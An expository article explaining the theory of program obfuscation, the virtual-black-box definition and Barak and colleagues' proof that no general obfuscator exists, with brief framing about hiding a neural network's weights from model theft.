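# Whether programs can be obfuscated, and what the answer means for hiding a model's internals

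## What it means to hide how a program works

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that it does the same job but hides how it does it. Typically, the program's owner wants a recipient to be able to run it on the recipient's own machine, but it contains something the owner wants to keep secret, such as an algorithm that took years to develop or a cryptographic key. The recipient gets all of the code, and can read it, stop the program partway through, or change a line and see what happens. The owner wants the recipient to learn nothing from this beyond what they could learn by running it on chosen inputs and looking at the outputs.

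Software companies already use a form of obfuscation. The blog post *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* describes the usual techniques: programmers tangle the order in which instructions run, split important constants into pieces and scatter them through the code, or encrypt parts of the program and ship it with the decryption key, which it needs to run. These measures slow reverse engineers down, but a skilled one with enough time and good tools can get past most of them. Barak (2016), in *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation*, counts the DVD Content Scrambling System among the practical attempts that attackers broke. For a real solution, he requires that reverse engineering the program be infeasible rather than just tedious, in the way that reading a securely encrypted message without the key is infeasible.

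### The one-way compiler

The hope that programs could be obfuscated is as old as public-key cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed encryption schemes in which anybody could encrypt a message using published information but only the owner of a secret could decrypt it. No good candidate for such a scheme existed yet, so they argued that one was plausible. One of their arguments appears at length in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010), the full version of a 2001 conference paper that founded much of the theory of obfuscation. The argument starts with an ordinary encryption scheme, where the same secret key encrypts and decrypts. The key's owner would write the encryption procedure as a program containing the key, use what Diffie and Hellman called "a one-way compiler" to translate it into machine code so confusing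 that nobody could work out the reverse procedure, and publish the result.

They said the encryption procedure had to be too complicated for anyone to identify from examples of its inputs and outputs, because otherwise confusing code would protect nothing. They also said the confusing version could be larger and slower than the original without much harm. Both remarks have counterparts in the modern definition.

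There were reasons to think programs could be obfuscated. Code can be hard to understand even when nobody has tried to make it so. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any non-trivial property of what those programs compute. Barak gives a ten-line program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and prints a greeting if it finds one. Predicting whether it will ever print the greeting would require settling Goldbach's conjecture. But results like these concern the hardest cases among all possible programs. They don't establish that one can reliably turn a particular program into a hard case, and Barak and colleagues therefore called that inference highly speculative.

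### Programs, adversaries and two kinds of access

Answering the question requires a precise definition of a program. The simplest for this purpose is the circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes a fixed number of input bits and produces a fixed number of output bits. A circuit has no loops, so a program that runs for a limited time on inputs of limited length must have its loops unrolled to become a circuit, which makes it larger. |C| denotes the size of the circuit C. A circuit can be written as a string of bits, so one program can take the description of another as its input. The main impossibility proof depends on this property.

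Cryptographers call the person trying to understand the program the adversary. They assume nothing about the adversary's method of attack and limit only its running time. Formally, an adversary is any algorithm that may make random choices and that finishes within a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem, such as n² or n¹⁰ but not 2ⁿ. Such an algorithm is called "efficient". Without this limit most of cryptography would be pointless, because an adversary with unlimited time can try every key.

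An adversary who guesses keys at random will occasionally succeed, so definitions have to tolerate a small probability of failure. A probability is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually drops below 1/p(n) for every positive polynomial p. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ is not. Definitions use this threshold because an efficient adversary can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a negligible chance of success stays negligible under that many repetitions.

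Someone with black-box access to a program, also called oracle access, can choose inputs and see the outputs, but nothing else. Someone with white-box access has the program's full description. *Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* illustrates the difference with two people. Alice gets a copy of the obfuscated code and can study it on her own computer. Sam gets to use the original program, but it is on a computer inside an armoured box, so he can only send inputs and read outputs. An obfuscation method is good if Alice learns no more than Sam.

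Most of the examples use two kinds of function. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Given the output, no efficient algorithm can find an input that produces it, except with negligible probability. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, because nobody has published an efficient method for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. A pseudorandom function f_s has a secret key, or seed, s, and its outputs look random to anyone who can query it but does not have the seed. More precisely, every efficient algorithm that queries a function on inputs of its choice behaves the same way, up to a negligible difference, whether the function is f_s with a random seed or a truly random function, in which each output is chosen independently at random.

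This guarantee fails when someone hands over the code. Any program for f_s has to contain the seed in some form, and a reader may be able to extract it, after which the function no longer looks random. *Zero-Knowledge and Code Obfuscation* (Hada, 2000), one of the first attempts to define secure obfuscation, took this problem as its motivation. An obfuscator would let the owner give away a working program for f_s while keeping the seed secret.

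A trained neural network is also a program in this sense. The code that runs it is short. *Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) discusses a Python script by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that contains the complete algorithm for training and running a small GPT, the type of network behind chatbots, in about 200 lines. Production systems add extensive engineering for speed. Trained models of the same design differ in their weights, the numerical constants set by training. Computers store these numbers with finite precision, so each multiplication and addition in the network is a small circuit, and the whole model, for inputs up to a fixed length, is a large circuit with the weights wired in. If the model picks its words partly at random, the random bits can count as part of the input.

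Both kinds of access to such models occur in practice. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026), describing the danger of model theft, says that a cloud service exposes only a query interface, whereas a model installed on a user's device gives an adversary a white-box view of the software and memory.

### The three conditions

Barak and colleagues define an obfuscator for a collection of circuits as an algorithm O, allowed to toss coins, that meets three conditions.

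- Same function: for every circuit C in the collection, O(C) is a circuit that gives the same output as C on every input.
- Polynomial slowdown: there is a polynomial p such that |O(C)| ≤ p(|C|) for every C in the collection.
- Virtual black box (VBB): for every efficient adversary A there are an efficient algorithm S and a negligible function α such that, for every C in the collection,

|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

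The first two conditions don't require any secrecy, since an algorithm that returned the circuit unchanged would satisfy both. The limit on size still matters, because without it an algorithm could hide how any circuit works by replacing it with a table of its output for every possible input. The table depends only on the function, so it reveals nothing about how the circuit computed it. But for a circuit with 128 input bits, the table would have 2¹²⁸ rows, too many to write down.

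The formula in the third condition compares two experiments. On the left, the adversary A receives the obfuscated circuit O(C), runs in polynomial time, and outputs a single bit. Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] is the probability that this bit is 1, taken over the coin tosses of both the obfuscator and the adversary. On the right, the algorithm S, called the simulator, receives no code and has only black-box access to C, which the superscript in S^C denotes. Its only written input is 1^|C|, a string of |C| ones, which gives the circuit's size and allows S a running time that grows with that size. Obfuscation therefore doesn't have to hide the size of the program. The vertical bars around the two probabilities give their absolute difference, which may be at most α(|C|), a negligible amount. Since α shrinks as |C| grows, an owner can increase security by padding the program with useless gates before obfuscating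 it.

The order of the clauses "for every", "there are" and "for every" matters. Someone proving an obfuscator secure can tailor the simulator S to each adversary A. But the same S has to work for every circuit C in the collection, so nobody can build a particular circuit's secret into it. S can get information about C only by querying it.

Suppose C contains a secret key and its outputs reveal nothing about the key's first bit. An obfuscator that returns C unchanged hides nothing, and the condition correctly rules it out. An adversary can read the key in the code and output its first bit, so it outputs 1 with certainty if the key begins with 1 and never otherwise. A simulator with only black-box access cannot distinguish the two kinds of circuit, so it must output 1 with about the same probability for both. For at least one kind, that probability differs from the adversary's by about a half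 or more.

### Why the definition needs a simulator

The definition uses a second, imaginary algorithm because it is hard to define directly what it means for the adversary to learn nothing. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on this style of proof, explains the difficulty using ordinary encryption. Suppose encryption counted as secure if an adversary who sees the encrypted message cannot output any information about the original. The adversary may already know that the message is in English, and can output that fact however good the encryption is. So the definition instead compares the real world with an ideal world that is secure by construction, where the adversary gets the length of the message and any side information that was already available, but no encrypted message. If the adversary there can produce the same information as the adversary in the real world, then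 the encrypted message added nothing.

To prove that a scheme meets such a definition, we have to construct the ideal-world algorithm, called the simulator. The standard simulator runs a copy of the real adversary. It cannot produce the encrypted message that the adversary takes as input, so it gives the adversary an encryption of a string of zeros instead. If this swap noticeably changed the adversary's answers, the adversary could distinguish encryptions of different messages, which contradicts the assumption about the encryption scheme.

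With obfuscation, the recipient is supposed to be able to run the program, so the ideal world has to include black-box access to it. Security means that the code reveals nothing beyond what that access reveals, so what stays hidden depends on what the program does when it runs. Barak illustrates the two extremes with a credit card number. If a program outputs the number when someone types in 0, every faithful rewriting of the program will do the same, and no obfuscator can prevent this. If the number occurs only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, the obfuscated version should not reveal it. The cases people care about lie between these extremes. Barak's example is a program that holds the key to all of his encrypted email, decrypts any message it is given, and prints the text only if the message concerns one particular project. He could give a VBB-obfuscated copy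 to a colleague before going on holiday. She could read the mail about the project but could not extract the key and read the rest.

### Four strengths of the guarantee

The adversary in the formula above outputs only one bit, which may seem odd because someone reading stolen source code wants more than a yes or a no. Barak and colleagues considered four versions of the condition, which differ in what the adversary is trying to produce.

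The most demanding version, indistinguishable output, places no restriction on what the adversary A outputs. Whatever A prints after studying O(C), the simulator must print something computationally indistinguishable from it, meaning that no efficient algorithm, given a sample of one or the other, can tell which it has with more than a negligible advantage. A somewhat weaker version fixes a relation between the original program and the adversary's output, such as "the output is a program that agrees with the original on many randomly chosen inputs", and the simulator must satisfy that relation about as often as the adversary does. In a still weaker version, the adversary tries to compute a function of the program, so each program has exactly one right answer, such as the decryption key in the email example. The weakest version, which the formula uses, allows only a predicate, a property that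 a program either has or lacks, such as whether the first bit of the key is 1.

The informal slogan suggests requiring indistinguishable output, and Barak uses this requirement when he explains virtual black boxes to general readers. It is impossible to meet because the adversary can output the obfuscated program itself, and this has little to do with secrets.

Let C compute a pseudorandom function with a random seed, and use the relation just mentioned, agreement on many randomly chosen inputs. The adversary outputs O(C), which always satisfies the relation because it computes the same function as C. The simulator has to write a program for the function after only polynomially many queries, and a randomly chosen test input is almost certainly not one it has queried. If C computed a truly random function, the value at the test input would be independent of the answers the simulator had received,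 so its program could match that value only by chance. If the simulator did noticeably better with the pseudorandom function, then running it and testing its program would efficiently distinguish the pseudorandom function from a random one, which is impossible by definition. So the simulator fails, and the relation version of VBB fails with it. The version with indistinguishable output also fails, because a distinguisher can run the same test.

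*Cryptographic obfuscation and ‘unhackable’ software* illustrates this with a program that contains a signing key and issues digital certificates on request. Alice, who has the obfuscated code, and Sam, who has the box, can both obtain as many valid certificates as they like. When Sam loses access to the box, he can't sign anything more, but Alice still has the program and can keep signing forever. If Sam could have used his queries to write his own signing program, he would be able to forge signatures, and the signature scheme would be insecure. Alice's only advantage is that she has a working program, which the owner meant her to have.

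Hada had run into the same obstacle a year before the 2001 paper. His first definition was too weak, and his second was too strong. The first picked the seed s at random and required the simulator's output to look like the adversary's. Every obfuscator meets this requirement, even one that changes nothing, because the simulator can pick its own random seed s′, obfuscate the function f_s′, run the adversary on the result, and print the adversary's output. Both seeds are random, so the two outputs have the same distribution. Hada then required the outputs to look alike even when compared alongside the obfuscated program the adversary had received. This prevents the simulator from using a fresh seed, but now no simulator can match an adversary that prints its own input, unless the function is easy to learn from queries. He settled for defining security against one specified adversary at a time.

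Barak and colleagues allowed all adversaries but restricted the answers they could give. If the answer must be a single bit, an adversary can't answer with a copy of the program. The fresh-seed trick also fails, because the condition must hold for each circuit C separately, and a simulator that studies a different circuit gets that circuit's bit. The function version also blocks copying, because it accepts only one right answer per program, while an obfuscated program is one of many texts that compute the same function. This version has no such quick refutation, but the impossibility theorem still rules it out.

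The one-bit condition can rule out recovery of a whole key, even though it restricts the adversary's answer to a single bit. An adversary that could recover the key from the code could also report any one bit of it. If black-box access gives no clue to those bits, the condition rules out every such report, and so the adversary cannot recover the key.

Still, the one-bit version is a weak guarantee for an obfuscator. Barak and colleagues say it is too weak for many of the applications they had in mind, although it may be useful where protection against reverse engineering is the only goal. They chose it because they were proving an impossibility. An obfuscator that met any of the three stronger versions would also meet this one, so proving that no obfuscator can meet it rules out all four. If they had refuted only the version with indistinguishable output, readers could have objected that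 the definition was unreasonable. For the same reason, they consider only deterministic programs, and they state the result for circuits as well as for Turing machines, the standard model of programs that accept inputs of any length. Obfuscating Turing machines is harder, and they show that anyone who could do it could also obfuscate circuits.

### When there is nothing left to hide

Functions that can be learned completely from a small number of queries meet the definition trivially. Hada's example is the function f_s(x) = x ⊕ s, which takes an n-bit input x and flips the bits where the secret string s has a 1. If the input is n zeros, the output is s. With s = 1011, for example, the query 0000 returns 1011. After that one query, someone with black-box access knows the whole function and can write a program for it. A program that outputs 1 when its input is smaller than a secret number and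 0 otherwise takes slightly longer to learn. Each query can halve the range in which the number may lie, so 64 queries are enough to find a 64-bit secret.

Functions of this kind are learnable from queries, meaning that an efficient algorithm L with only black-box access can reconstruct a program that computes exactly the same function. Barak and colleagues point out that every class of learnable functions is trivially obfuscatable. To obfuscate C, run L with C as its black box and publish the program that L writes as O(C). This program computes the same function as C, and it is not too large because L runs in polynomial time. It is also secure, because the simulator has the same black-box access and can run L to produce a program with exactly the same distribution as O(C). The simulator then gives this program to the adversary and outputs whatever the adversary outputs, so the two probabilities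 in the formula are equal and α is zero. The argument also works for the version with indistinguishable output, since the simulator can now print a working program, which it could not do before.

Publishing C itself could be a mistake even when the function is learnable, because the code may contain things that don't affect its outputs, such as the credit card number in the comment. L has no access to the code, so the program it produces cannot contain them. In Hada's example, using L is unnecessary if the code consists of only the seed, and an obfuscator that does nothing is then perfectly secure.

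A program can count as obfuscated even if anybody can discover its secret in one query, because the definition requires only that the code reveal nothing beyond what the outputs reveal, and here the outputs reveal everything. Diffie and Hellman meant to exclude this case when they required that the encryption procedure be hard to identify from its inputs and outputs. Obfuscation can protect a secret only if the function that depends on it is hard to learn from queries, as pseudorandom functions are. Barak and colleagues built their counterexample with a function of this sort, closely related to a password check.

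## Why no method can hide every program

A general obfuscator has to work on every program, so one family of programs on which every obfuscator fails proves that no general obfuscator exists. Barak and colleagues constructed such a family in their 2001 conference paper and a stronger one in later versions. Their argument is easiest to follow when the adversary holds two obfuscated programs. The proof then combines the two programs into one and adapts the result to circuits, which takes most of the effort.

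### Two programs and a secret password

The program C contains two strings, α and β, each k bits long and chosen at random. (The definition of VBB used α for a negligible function. From here on, α is a secret string and ε is the negligible function.) On input α, C outputs β, and on any other input it outputs k zeros. It works like a login screen that shows a secret message to anyone who types the right password.

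The program D contains the same two strings, but its input is the text of another program. D runs that program on α and outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise. Suppose k = 4, α = 0110 and β = 1011. If someone gives D the text of C, D runs C on 0110, gets 1011, and outputs 1. If someone gives D a program that flips every bit of its input, D gets 1001 and outputs 0.

The proof also uses a program Z that outputs k zeros on every input and differs from C on only one of the 2ᵏ inputs. Someone holding obfuscated code can easily tell whether it came from C or from Z, while someone limited to queries almost never can.

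Suppose an obfuscator O could protect two programs at once. In the VBB condition for pairs, the adversary A gets both obfuscated texts, and the simulator S can query both original functions. Their chances of outputting 1 must still differ by at most the negligible amount ε.

The adversary that defeats O runs the second program it is given on the text of the first and reports the result. Given O(C) and O(D), it runs O(D) on the text of O(C). O(D) computes the same function as D, so it outputs 1 for any program that maps α to β. O(C) is such a program because it computes the same function as C. The adversary therefore outputs 1 every time, however thoroughly O has scrambled the two texts.

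If the adversary holds O(Z) and O(D) instead, the program it feeds to O(D) outputs only zeros. The result is 1 only if β happens to consist entirely of zeros, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ. (The 2001 paper gave this probability as 0, which leaves out the all-zero β. The later versions have 2⁻ᵏ.)

The simulator has no text to feed to D. It can tell C from Z only if one of its queries returns a nonzero answer. A query to C returns a nonzero answer only if the query is α. A query to D returns a 1 only if the simulator has written a program that outputs β when run on α, and a program written without knowing β has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of doing that.

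Suppose k = 128 and we allow 2⁴⁰ queries, about a trillion, which would take 18 minutes at a billion queries a second. The chance of hitting α is about 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁸⁸, or one in 3 × 10²⁶. The chance of getting a 1 from D is just as small. A year of queries at the same speed would raise these chances only to about 2⁻⁷³.

The proof thus rests on three statements about probabilities, taken over the random choice of α and β and all coin tosses:

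- Pr[A(O(C), O(D)) = 1] = 1
- Pr[A(O(Z), O(D)) = 1] = 2⁻ᵏ
- |Pr[S^{C,D}(1ᵏ) = 1] − Pr[S^{Z,D}(1ᵏ) = 1]| ≤ 2^(−Ω(k))

The expression 2^(−Ω(k)) means at most 2^(−ck) for some constant c > 0, once k is large enough. The bound holds for every efficient S, because a polynomial number of queries is tiny compared with 2ᵏ.

These statements contradict the VBB condition, which requires S to output 1 about as often as A does. So S must output 1 with probability at least 1 − ε when the black box contains C, and at most 2⁻ᵏ + ε when it contains Z. These probabilities differ by nearly 1, but by the third statement they must be almost equal. No simulator can meet these requirements, so no obfuscator can protect every pair of programs.

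### Why scrambling the code doesn't help

The adversary D in this proof runs O(C) on one input and checks the result. It never tries to understand the code, unlike the readers Diffie and Hellman's one-way compiler was meant to defeat. The obfuscator has to preserve the result D checks because the obfuscated program must still behave like the original.

Barak and colleagues say that all their impossibility proofs rest on the same difference between having a program and having black-box access to the function it computes. A program is a short description of the function that other programs can take as input. A black box provides no such description. It returns the function's output for one input at a time, and a full table of those outputs would be too long to write out.

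If C could be learned from queries, someone with only black-box access to C could write a program for it, give that program to D, and get the output 1, just as the adversary does. C must therefore be hard to learn from queries, and a password check with a long random password is about the simplest function that is.

The proof still has to handle programs that never stop. D runs whatever program it receives, and no algorithm can determine in general which programs will stop. D must therefore cut off each run after a fixed number of steps and output 0 if the program hasn't finished. If the limit were too low, D might cut off O(C) before it finished, and the attack would fail.

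The condition of polynomial slowdown prevents this. C takes about 10k steps on a k-bit input (the constant 10 is arbitrary), so O(C) takes at most p(10k) steps, where p is the polynomial that bounds O's slowdown. The proof fixes O before designing D, so D's time limit can depend on p. One can also pad both programs to take the same number of steps on all inputs of a given length, so that their timing reveals nothing.

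### Merging the two programs

An owner can't avoid this result by never giving anyone two obfuscated programs, because C and D can be merged into a single program. The merged program, written C#D, takes one extra bit at the start of its input. If the bit is 0, it runs C on the rest of the input, and if the bit is 1, it runs D. Black-box access to C#D is equivalent to black-box access to both C and D, because anyone who can query it can choose the bit.

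Someone who holds O(C#D) can get working programs for C and D by making two copies and fixing the extra bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. They can then run the D copy on the text of the C copy, which in effect runs the obfuscated program on a lightly edited copy of itself.

The rest of the argument carries over. The adversary always outputs 1 if the program was C#D, and outputs 1 with probability 2⁻ᵏ if it was Z#D. An algorithm with only black-box access behaves almost identically in the two cases. So no obfuscator for Turing machines exists, even one with unlimited running time. The proof does not rely on any unproven cryptographic assumption.

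It doesn't settle the matter for circuits, though. Turing machines are harder to obfuscate, so the easier task might still be possible.

### Why the merged program fails for circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so D can run O(C) only if the description of O(C) fits on D's input wires. With two separate circuits, it is easy to give D enough wires, because O(C) has size at most p(|C|).

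With the merged circuit, the adversary can't feed the C half into the D half, because the C half is too long to fit on the D half's input wires. The adversary gets each half by fixing one input bit of the obfuscated circuit O(C#D), so each half is as large as that whole circuit, and a circuit is always larger than its number of input wires. Adding input wires to D doesn't help, because it makes C#D larger, and so also the extracted C half.

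Barak and colleagues solved this by redesigning D so that it never receives the whole of C. The adversary runs C on α outside D, one gate at a time, and uses D as a helper at each gate. Running C on α would normally require knowing α, but if D gave α out, anyone with black-box access could get it too. So D encrypts the bits of α before giving them out, and the adversary computes on them without being able to read them.

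### Running a circuit on encrypted bits

The encryption scheme encrypts one bit at a time using a pseudorandom function f_K, which takes a string as long as its secret key K and outputs one bit. To encrypt a bit b, the scheme picks a random string r of that length and outputs the pair (r, f_K(r) ⊕ b), where ⊕ flips the first bit if the second is 1. Anyone with K can recompute f_K(r) and recover b. f_K(r) looks like a coin toss to everyone else, so the encrypted bit does too. Each bit has many possible encryptions, one for each r.

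The new D contains K, α and β, and it has three parts, merged by the same trick of adding selector bits to the input:

- E takes a position i and outputs an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
- Hom takes two encrypted bits and the truth table of a logical operation such as AND. It decrypts the two bits, applies the operation, and outputs an encryption of the result.
- B takes k encrypted bits and decrypts them. If they spell out β, it outputs α, and otherwise it outputs zeros.

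The inputs to all three parts are short, however large C is. With k = 128 and a 128-bit key, an encrypted bit is 129 bits long. The input to Hom is two encrypted bits and a four-bit truth table, or 262 bits in all. The input to B is 128 encrypted bits, or 16,512 bits.

Someone who holds an obfuscated circuit O(C#D) attacks it as follows.

1. Fix the selector bit both ways to get a circuit C′ that computes the same function as C, and a circuit D′ that computes the same function as D.
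2. Use the E part of D′ to get encryptions of all k bits of α.
3. Go through C′ gate by gate. For each gate, give Hom the encrypted bits on the gate's input wires and the gate's truth table, and write the encrypted result on its output wire.
4. Give the encrypted bits on the output wires of C′ to B. They spell out C′(α), which is β, so B returns α.
5. Run C′ on α in the ordinary way, and output 1 if the result contains anything but zeros.

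If the circuit came from C#D, this procedure outputs 1 unless β is all zeros, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. If the circuit came from Z#D, the last step always produces zeros, so the procedure never outputs 1. The attacker can work through the gates of C′ without knowing what any of them is for, because the output wires carry the right values even if O has rearranged the gates or added more.

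The attack is also fast. It runs D′ once for each gate of C′, and C′ and D′ are each about as large as the obfuscated program, so the running time grows roughly as the square of that program's size. An obfuscated program with a million gates requires about 10¹² gate evaluations, or under 20 minutes at a billion per second.

Encryption uses random strings, but the theorem concerns deterministic circuits, which always give the same answer to the same query. D therefore gets its strings by applying another pseudorandom function, with its own secret key, to the query. D also holds the encryption key, so it can decrypt data, compute on it, and encrypt the result. This means the construction doesn't need a homomorphic encryption scheme, which would let people without the key compute on encrypted data. Barak and colleagues list the existence of such schemes as a long-standing open problem.

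### Why queries to the new D reveal nothing

Anyone with black-box access to D can also query E, Hom and B, so they can run any circuit on the encrypted α. The proof has to show that they still can't learn α, except with negligible probability.

We replace the real answers from D with useless ones, step by step, and show that no efficient algorithm S could detect any of the replacements. We start with B, which outputs something other than zeros only for encryptions of the bits of β. Since β is random and E and Hom don't depend on it, S would have to guess all k bits to find such an input. So we can replace B with a part that always outputs zeros, and S will almost certainly not detect the change.

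Hom is harder to handle because its answers depend on the bits that S gives it. We replace these answers one at a time with encryptions of 0. If a replacement noticeably changed S's behavior, S would be distinguishing an encryption of 1 from an encryption of 0, and we could use S to break the encryption scheme.

But to use S in this way, we have to answer its earlier queries to Hom correctly, which requires decrypting the ciphertexts in them. So the scheme must remain secure against an attacker who can have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted until they receive the encrypted bit they have to guess. Cryptographers call this CCA1 security, and the scheme based on f_K has it. Once we receive the encrypted bit, we need no more decryptions, because every later answer from Hom is an encryption of 0.

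Finally, we replace the encryptions of the bits of α with encryptions of zeros, which S cannot distinguish from the originals either. Now nothing that S receives depends on α, so S can only guess α, and it succeeds with negligible probability. Each of the polynomially many replacements changes the probability that S outputs α by a negligible amount, so this probability is also negligible with the real D.

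An algorithm that cannot find α cannot tell C from Z by querying them, so its behaviour in the two cases differs only negligibly. For the original pair of programs, counting alone showed that the difference was at most 2^(−Ω(k)). Here Barak and colleagues claim only that it is negligible, because it depends on how hard the encryption is to break. A negligible difference is enough for the proof, because an adversary with the code can tell the two cases apart almost perfectly.

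The same proof, using C#D and Z#D, also refutes a VBB condition that seems slightly weaker than the usual one. This condition requires only that an adversary with the obfuscated versions of two circuits be about as good at telling the circuits apart as an algorithm that can only query them.

### Removing the assumption

The new D needs a pseudorandom function, and pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do. Cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, but nobody has proved it. So the theorem at this point is that if one-way functions exist, then circuit obfuscators do not.

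For efficient obfuscators, meaning those that run in polynomial time, Barak and colleagues remove the "if" by showing that such an obfuscator would itself provide a one-way function. They use a password check with a one-bit message. The circuit C_{α,b} outputs the bit b on input α and 0 on everything else. Define a function f that takes α, b and the obfuscator's coin tosses r, and outputs the obfuscated circuit:

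f(α, b, r) = O(C_{α,b}; r).

This function is easy to compute because O is efficient. It is also hard to invert. Suppose α and b are random. Someone who can only query C_{α,b} learns nothing about b unless they query it on α, so they can guess b with probability at most negligibly above one half. If O is a VBB obfuscator, someone who holds the obfuscated circuit can do no better.

The obfuscated circuit determines b, however. If b is 0, the circuit outputs 0 everywhere, and if b is 1, it outputs 1 somewhere. No circuit can do both, so any α, b and r that produce the given circuit must include the right b. Inverting f means finding such values, and since nobody can efficiently find b, nobody can efficiently invert f.

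So if an efficient VBB obfuscator for all circuits existed, one-way functions would exist, and then by the main theorem the obfuscator could not exist. This contradiction rules out such an obfuscator without assuming that one-way functions exist. The argument doesn't cover obfuscators that take longer than polynomial time, because f might then be too slow to compute. For those, the impossibility still depends on the existence of one-way functions.

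### Programs whose source code anyone can recover

The proof so far shows that an adversary can learn one bit, namely whether the program came from C#D or Z#D. The proof in the 2001 paper ended there. Its family of unobfuscatable functions was an equal mixture of the two kinds, and the secret bit recorded which kind a function was. In that version, when B recognised β, it output only a 1.

Because B outputs α in the later versions, Barak and colleagues can prove a much stronger result. They define an unobfuscatable circuit ensemble, a way of picking circuits at random that meets three conditions.

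- Efficient computability: the circuits have polynomial size, and an efficient algorithm can pick them.
- Unlearnability: there is an efficiently computable function π such that π(C) looks like a random string to anyone who can only query a randomly picked circuit C.
- Reverse-engineerability: there is an efficient algorithm that, given any circuit C′ that computes the same function as a circuit C in the family, outputs the exact text of C.

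Adding a third piece to C#D produces such a family. This piece contains the full text of D and a new random string γ. It outputs both on input α, and zeros on every other input. The secret π is the string γ.

Anyone who holds a program that computes the same function as the merged circuit can split it into its three pieces and find α by the gate-by-gate attack. They can then run the C piece on α to get β, and the new piece on α to get the text of D and γ. With these they can write out the original circuit exactly. But someone who can only query the program almost never queries it at α, and cannot guess even the first bit of γ with a probability noticeably better than one half.

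No obfuscator appears anywhere in this result. The recovery algorithm works on every equivalent circuit, whoever wrote it and by whatever method. Barak and colleagues point out that we can therefore relax the requirements on an obfuscator a long way and it will still fail:

- It may be any random process, with no limit on its running time.
- It may fail on most of the family, as long as it works on a non-negligible fraction.
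- It may protect only one property, fixed in advance, such as the first bit of γ, against only one adversary, also fixed in advance.

The third relaxation matters because the definition of VBB requires protecting every property against every efficient adversary, and it might have failed only because that requirement is so strong. Versions of the argument also cover obfuscators that only approximately preserve the program's outputs, and programs as simple as the constant-depth threshold circuits of TC0. The same techniques refute one conjectured analogue of Rice's theorem for circuits. Barak and colleagues concluded that the idea of a virtual black box is inherently flawed as a goal for general-purpose obfuscators.

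### A world in which circuits can be obfuscated

Complexity theorists often examine a proof by imagining that every program and every adversary can call some extra function F, known as an oracle, in a single step. A proof relativizes if it remains valid whatever F is. The proofs for two programs and for Turing machines relativize because they involve only running the programs. The proof for single circuits doesn't, which Barak and colleagues show by describing an F that makes efficient circuit obfuscation possible.

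F has two parts. The labelling part takes a circuit C of size k and a random k-bit string r, and returns a random 6k-bit label that is different for every pair (C, r). The evaluation part takes a label and an input y, and returns the labelled circuit's output on y, or an error if the label isn't valid. The obfuscator gets a label for C and publishes a small circuit that contains the label and passes it, along with any input, to the evaluation part.

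The label looks like a random string, so holding it gives the adversary no more than black-box access to C. A simulator can give the adversary a random 6k-bit string as the label and answer evaluation calls for it by querying C. The adversary could detect the simulation by calling the evaluation part with another valid label that it had not obtained from the labelling part. But at most 2²ᵏ of the 2⁶ᵏ possible strings are labels for circuits of this size, so a guess succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁴ᵏ, or 2⁻⁵¹² for k = 128.

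The gate-by-gate attack fails in this world because the obfuscated program has no small gates to work through. The program does all its computation in a single call to F, and the input to that call is longer than the whole merged circuit. Barak and colleagues assume that a circuit of size s can make calls of total length at most s, so D, which is only part of the merged circuit, is too small to make the call, with or without encryption. The attack works in the ordinary world because every ordinary circuit, however large, consists of gates with one or two inputs, and Hom can handle those gates one at a time.

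Even in the world with F, no method can obfuscate every pair of circuits, because one can make D large enough to call F on the obfuscated C. An owner in that world could safely publish one obfuscated circuit but not, in general, two.

No such F exists as an ordinary program, so the oracle does not affect whether obfuscation is possible in practice. It does show that the theorem about circuits cannot be proved merely by running programs and comparing their outputs, because such a proof would also hold in the world with F. Barak and colleagues take this as evidence that the result is not trivial, and as further evidence that relativization is a poor guide to what mathematicians can prove.

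They also found a restricted setting in which the circuit proof does work with an oracle. Suppose F accepts only inputs of one fixed length ℓ, and the circuits may be larger than ℓ. D can then contain a gate for F. Hom gets one extra operation, which decrypts ℓ encrypted bits, applies F to them and encrypts the result, and the attack works as before. Cryptographers sometimes model a hash function as a random function of this kind that everyone can call. By this result, even an ideal hash function would not make VBB obfuscation possible for all circuits that use it.

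## How far the impossibility reaches, and which programs escape it

Nobody would write the program C#D for practical use, because half of it exists only to help an attacker find a password. Barak and colleagues themselves call the counterexample "somewhat contrived". A software owner could reasonably reply that their own program contains nothing like it, and that an obfuscator may still exist for every program people want to hide.

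The impossibility holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited running time or only has to hide one fixed bit. It could still be avoided by letting the obfuscated program make occasional mistakes, or by obfuscating only simpler programs or programs that people actually use.

### Programs that make mistakes

If an obfuscator may change a program's outputs slightly, we have to decide how to count the errors. Suppose a program outputs 1 for a valid digital signature and 0 for anything else. A program that always outputs 0 is useless for checking signatures, but it agrees with the first program on almost all inputs because almost every string is an invalid signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can even find an input on which the two programs differ.

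Barak and colleagues therefore count errors separately for each input. The obfuscator tosses coins, so its output is a random circuit, which we can call Q. They call Q an ε-approximate implementation of a function f if, for every input x,

Pr[Q(x) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over the choice of Q, and ε is now any small error probability. This excludes the program that always outputs 0, because it is certain to be wrong on a valid signature.

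The gate-by-gate attack can fail against such a program because the encrypted bits it sends to Hom depend on how the gates of the C half are arranged. An obfuscator could pick the C half at random from exponentially many equivalent circuits, work out one query the attack will make on it, and build the D half to answer that query wrongly. If each version of the C half leads to a different query, any given input is almost never the corrupted one, so the program is a good approximation even though the attack always fails.

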